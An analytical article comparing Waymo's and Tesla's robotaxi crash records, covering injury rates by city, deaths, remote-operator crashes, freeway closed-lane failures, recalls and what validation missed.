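Waymo's comparison with human drivers still doesn't adjust for the higher risk of driving late at night, because Waymo has no figures for human mileage by hour. The human average also includes drunk and tired drivers, so a robotaxi can have a lower crash rate than the average without being safer than a careful driver. And robotaxis drive part of the time with nobody inside to get hurt, though this can't explain a lower rate of crashes that set off an airbag.

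### Waymo's injury record

By this method, Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%.

| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
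| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All five | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does, so the size of the reduction depends heavily on estimating the human rate correctly. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the overall reduction would be 74%. Airbag crashes, for which Waymo makes no correction, were also 82% less frequent. The estimated human rate would have to be more than five times too high for the advantage to disappear.

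Waymo's researchers used the methods of their earlier papers in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The 2024 paper covered 7.1 million miles, and the 2025 paper 56.7 million. Waymo also publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, did its own analysis of almost 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's figure, and 68% fewer crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have told the police. IIHS had to judge which crashes were that serious from the descriptions in the crash reports. It thought people would have reported only 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving cars.

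The IIHS results also varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin it had 4% more, but Collision Repair Mag notes that the researchers had data from only about 555,000 miles there. Waymo's own table shows a larger reduction in San Francisco, 90%, but it counts only injuries and also includes later years. Waymo says the share of crashes that people report may differ between cities, which would affect both analyses.

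The reinsurer Swiss Re used insurance claims instead of police records in two studies with Waymo. Over 25 million miles, there were 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims against Waymo than against human drivers. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer cars with better safety equipment explain little of Waymo's advantage.

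### Who hit whom

The reduction is much larger for some kinds of crash than for others. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, and seven with pedestrians instead of an expected 93. But they had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 24 more, somebody hit it from another direction. Two involved no contact with the Waymo, and in the remaining four, fault was mixed or unclear. The review relies on Waymo's own descriptions, but they fit the low crash rate at junctions.

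A driverless car that is hit from behind can be partly at fault. Many of Waymo's apparent mistakes involved stopping in a bad place or for too long. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't yet cleared for freeways onto US 101, where it stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. After more than two minutes, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. In another case, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for over eight minutes. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars more reluctant to move after a crash because of the Cruise dragging, in which case a rule that would have prevented the dragging injury made the teenager's injury worse.

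The Santa Monica crash was the only one of the 78 in which a moving Waymo hit somebody or something and could plausibly have been partly at fault. The car was going 17 mph, 40 feet outside a school zone with a 15 mph limit.

### Deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate death rate because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistical test. Instead, it reports 95% fewer crashes causing death or serious injury than human drivers would have had, which implies about three such crashes instead of 58.

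At least two people died in crashes involving Waymo's cars in the five areas during this period:

- In January 2025 a car doing about 95 mph hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo waiting at a red light, according to Humanoid Liability, a website about robots and the law.
- In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a parking lot, and another car then hit him. A former Waymo adviser quoted in Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* wrote that Waymo was "apparently not at fault".

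A third death occurred after the period covered by Waymo's analysis. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a car hit a man in Dallas in August 2026 and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

None of these deaths is evidence of a software error, but the human death rate also includes crashes in which the driver was blameless, so a fair comparison has to count these deaths too. At the 2022 American rate, 271 million miles would produce between three and four deaths. If the two listed above were the only ones, a car as dangerous as the average human driver would have about a 30% chance of matching or beating that record over the same distance. The comparison is rough because the national rate also includes driving on freeways and country roads.

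Waymo has tried to fill the gap by simulating fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software avoids common human errors, such as speeding, but simulating crashes caused by people can't reveal deaths that only a robotaxi would cause.

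### Tesla's first two million miles

In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), Brad Munchen, a writer sharply critical of Tesla, counted the crashes Tesla reported to NHTSA. He found 24 incidents involving driverless robotaxis in nearly 2 million miles through September 2026, or about one per 80,000 miles. Because there were so few incidents, the 95% range is wide, from one per 56,000 miles to one per 130,000.

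Tesla's 24 incidents include minor ones, so its crash rate can't be compared directly with Waymo's rate of one injury crash per 1.5 million miles. Doing so would make Tesla's cars look nearly 20 times as dangerous. Jang's estimates for Waymo are a better match because they use the same kind of federal report as Munchen's count. The estimates are 10.2 crashes per million miles in Austin and 2.9 in Phoenix. Tesla's rate is about 12, with a range from 8 to 18, so it may be doing about as well as Waymo does in Austin or several times worse than Waymo does in Phoenix. Jang's figures are probably too high for fast-growing cities, which would make Tesla look better by comparison.

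Munchen mentions one injury crash involving a driverless Tesla, which put somebody in hospital. If that was the only one, Tesla's rate is about 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, slightly lower than Waymo's 0.67. But the 95% range runs from 0.01 to 2.8, so the true rate could be far below Waymo's or about four times as high.

Some comparisons with human drivers have the same problem. Popa (2026), in *Tesla FSD "acid test" vs Austin robotaxi crash reality*, put Tesla's rate in Austin at one crash per 57,000 miles and called it four times worse than the human average. If human drivers would have reported only 22% of those crashes, as IIHS estimated for earlier robotaxi crashes, the comparable rate would be one per 259,000 miles and the gap would disappear. Human drivers would probably report a larger share of the crashes recorded now, because in 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the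 most minor incidents.

Munchen also argues that the robotaxis are becoming less safe, because incidents rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. But mileage rose faster. In July, Tesla announced that the robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles in total, so roughly four fifths of the 2 million miles and at most three quarters of the incidents came after that announcement. The incident rate per mile may have fallen, although 24 incidents are too few to be sure.

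Compton reports Tesla's claim of "zero notable incidents" in those first 380,000 miles. Munchen counted six incidents involving Tesla's driverless cars in May and June alone, which casts doubt on that claim. All six could have been trivial, but no one can check the claim until Tesla defines "notable".

### When a remote driver crashes

In five of Tesla's robotaxi crashes, a remote operator was steering. Three of these happened after Tesla began removing safety monitors in January 2026. In four of the five, the robotaxi had stopped or couldn't continue before the operator took control. Tesla's reports still listed the self-driving system as engaged, and two didn't record the remote operator in the field meant for it. Munchen found no similar crash in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

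A person was driving in these crashes, so they weren't software errors in the usual sense. But they happened because the service depends on people to move stuck cars. If all three recent ones are among the 24 driverless incidents, excluding them changes Tesla's rate to about one incident per 95,000 miles. That would be the right rate for judging the software's driving, though passengers and pedestrians would care about the original one.

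Waymo also depends on people, though its remote staff only advise the car. Waymo says an outside audit found that its remote assistance programme follows industry best practices. Remote advice can still prevent or cause crashes, so Waymo's crash rate doesn't measure the software's performance alone.

### Closed lanes

Waymo's cars drove into closed sections of freeway at least 13 times before the company's June 2026 recall, with six cases in Phoenix in April and seven in San Francisco in May (American Bazaar, 2026). The software sometimes failed to detect the closure signs and sometimes gave priority to avoiding a different hazard.

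Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May and recalled the software in 3,871 cars in June, according to NHTSA. (A software recall usually means an update.) After Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year, Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight more cases of cars entering closed lanes between October 1 and November 6. Waymo then changed the software to keep its cars away from closed lanes, but within days three more drove into lanes that workers had marked off with cones.

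California's Department of Motor Vehicles had also been following the problem. On November 5 three Waymos entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

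On November 11 the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety," according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also stopped driverless freeway rides in other states. The department pointed out that the new cases came after earlier restrictions and fixes, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

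On November 19 Waymo filed two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its driverless cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for the closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo uses its vision-language model to interpret such signals, among other tasks.

Two earlier recalls also involved lanes that were normally open but had temporarily become unsafe or illegal to use. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymos that stopped for a school bus but moved off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road.

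### What validation missed

Any safety engineer would list a closed freeway lane as a hazard, so oversight alone doesn't explain the problem. Waymo's tests either included too few realistic closures or were scored too generously when the software handled most of them.

The repeat failures reflect worse on Waymo's validation than the original ones because by summer the company knew about the fault, had recordings of at least 13 cases and had written a fix. The cars would need to handle about 3,000 closures without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the fixed software fails at fewer than one closure in 1,000. Waymo hasn't said how many closures it tested or how many its cars passed correctly, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate.

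The runtime check, which is supposed to reject plans that break traffic laws, apparently didn't stop the cars either. Waymo hasn't explained what the check did in these cases. It may have relied on the main software's classification of the lane as open, and so treated driving into it as legal. Or it may have detected the cones but rated the danger too low.

Tesla's fleet drives millions of highway miles a day under supervision, so customers' cars have probably recorded thousands of closures, which is a fair argument for fleet data. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in 2025. But Tesla's recordings don't show that its software handles closures well without a driver. Its driverless cars do little highway driving, so they have rarely encountered closures.

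Supporters of engineered validation would be partly right to reply that Waymo and the regulators limited the risk before a closure incident led to a reported injury. However, Waymo's nationwide pause in November followed California's order, so the company's own safety process had not stopped the rides sooner. The state now wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways.

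The 82% figure doesn't reflect any of these freeway failures because Waymo leaves freeways out of the analysis, having driven too few miles on them. Even on ordinary streets, a car that enters a closed lane without hurting anyone doesn't raise the injury rate. A crash record can therefore look excellent even when the cars have a serious fault that hasn't injured anyone yet.

### Lidar and maps

The difference in sensors could explain much of any safety gap between Waymo and Tesla. Cameras can read signs, lidar measures distance precisely, and radar keeps working in heavy rain, fog and dust. Waymo argues that using all three gives the car a better view and some protection if one performs badly. Thirumalai told Axios that when Waymo trained its models without one or more of the sensors, the models could see much less. That test is more direct evidence than a comparison of two companies, but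 Waymo did not say how many crashes the extra sensors prevent.

The case for using only cameras is partly about scale. Cameras are cheap enough to put in every car a company sells, and Tesla has done so, which helped it build a huge fleet to collect data from. Waymo's sensors collect richer data, but its cars are more expensive and there are only a few thousand of them.

Maps also have advantages and drawbacks. Waymo's cars start with detailed knowledge of lanes and signs, so their computers can focus on what is new. The maps also help Waymo test its software before its first passenger ride in a city. But as Wayve argues, somebody has to draw the maps for each new city, and they are unlikely to show closures, floods or police officers. Waymo updates its maps continuously and treats them as one source of information among several. It hasn't blamed them for the freeway incidents.

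### Other differences between the companies

Where a company operates can also greatly affect its crash rate. By Waymo's figures, the injury rate for human drivers is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. If Tesla chooses quiet, low-speed zones, it could have a lower crash rate than Waymo even if its software is worse. Waymo adjusts for location by comparing its cars with human drivers in the same areas. Nobody can make that comparison properly for Tesla without knowing how many miles its cars drove in each part of each city.

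Waymo also has far more experience. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, so comparing its current record with Tesla's first 2 million miles is unfair to Tesla. But Waymo's early record was very good. Over the first 3.8 million miles that Swiss Re studied, nobody made an injury claim for which Waymo was responsible.

A cautious company can also improve its crash record without better driving software, by cancelling rides in bad weather, avoiding difficult junctions or waiting longer to remove the safety driver. This caution could be partly a result of engineered validation, if the company waits because of its safety case. Waymo's crash rate doesn't show whether its procedures made it cautious or whether a cautious company was more likely to adopt them.

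### Other robotaxi companies

Comparing more companies would help, but few publish the necessary data. IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because the others didn't publish their driverless mileage. It identified 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and ten for Zoox, but without mileage those counts don't show which company was safer. Cruise's failure shows, however, that having lidar, maps and engineered safety rules isn't enough.

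The largest gap in these crash records is in China. Apollo Go, the internet company Baidu's robotaxi service, announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver, about 60 times Tesla's total. But the mileage alone is almost no evidence of safety, because the Chinese government doesn't publish crash data. A researcher at UC Berkeley also told Understanding AI that censors delete posts about self-driving cars' problems.

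In one widely known failure in China, Apollo Go's cars suddenly stopped across Wuhan in early April 2026, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Calculations based on miles driven usually treat each car's failures as independent. If one fault can stop hundreds of cars at once, a fleet may have a clean record for years and then cause many crashes in a few minutes.

Wayve would be the most useful addition, since only some of its cars have lidar. But its London rides began with safety drivers, so it has no comparable driverless record yet.

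### What two companies can show

Waymo and Tesla differ in their software design, sensors, maps, service areas, remote help, experience and caution. Even if each difference raised or lowered the crash rate by a fixed amount, separating their effects would take comparable data from at least eight services. With only two services, any of the seven differences could account for the whole gap in crash rates.

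Waymo is only one company, but its record is enough to show that a service with lidar, detailed maps and a separate checking layer can spread to several large cities and injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. It doesn't show that all of those parts are necessary.

Tesla could soon provide a similar test of driving with cameras alone. Only one injury crash in about 7 million driverless miles would rule out, with 95% confidence, an injury-crash rate higher than Waymo's 0.67 per million miles. The evidence would be stronger if the miles came from ordinary city traffic and not mainly from quiet zones. Tesla would also have to disclose whether its robotaxis have an independent check before the result could be used to argue that such checks are unnecessary.
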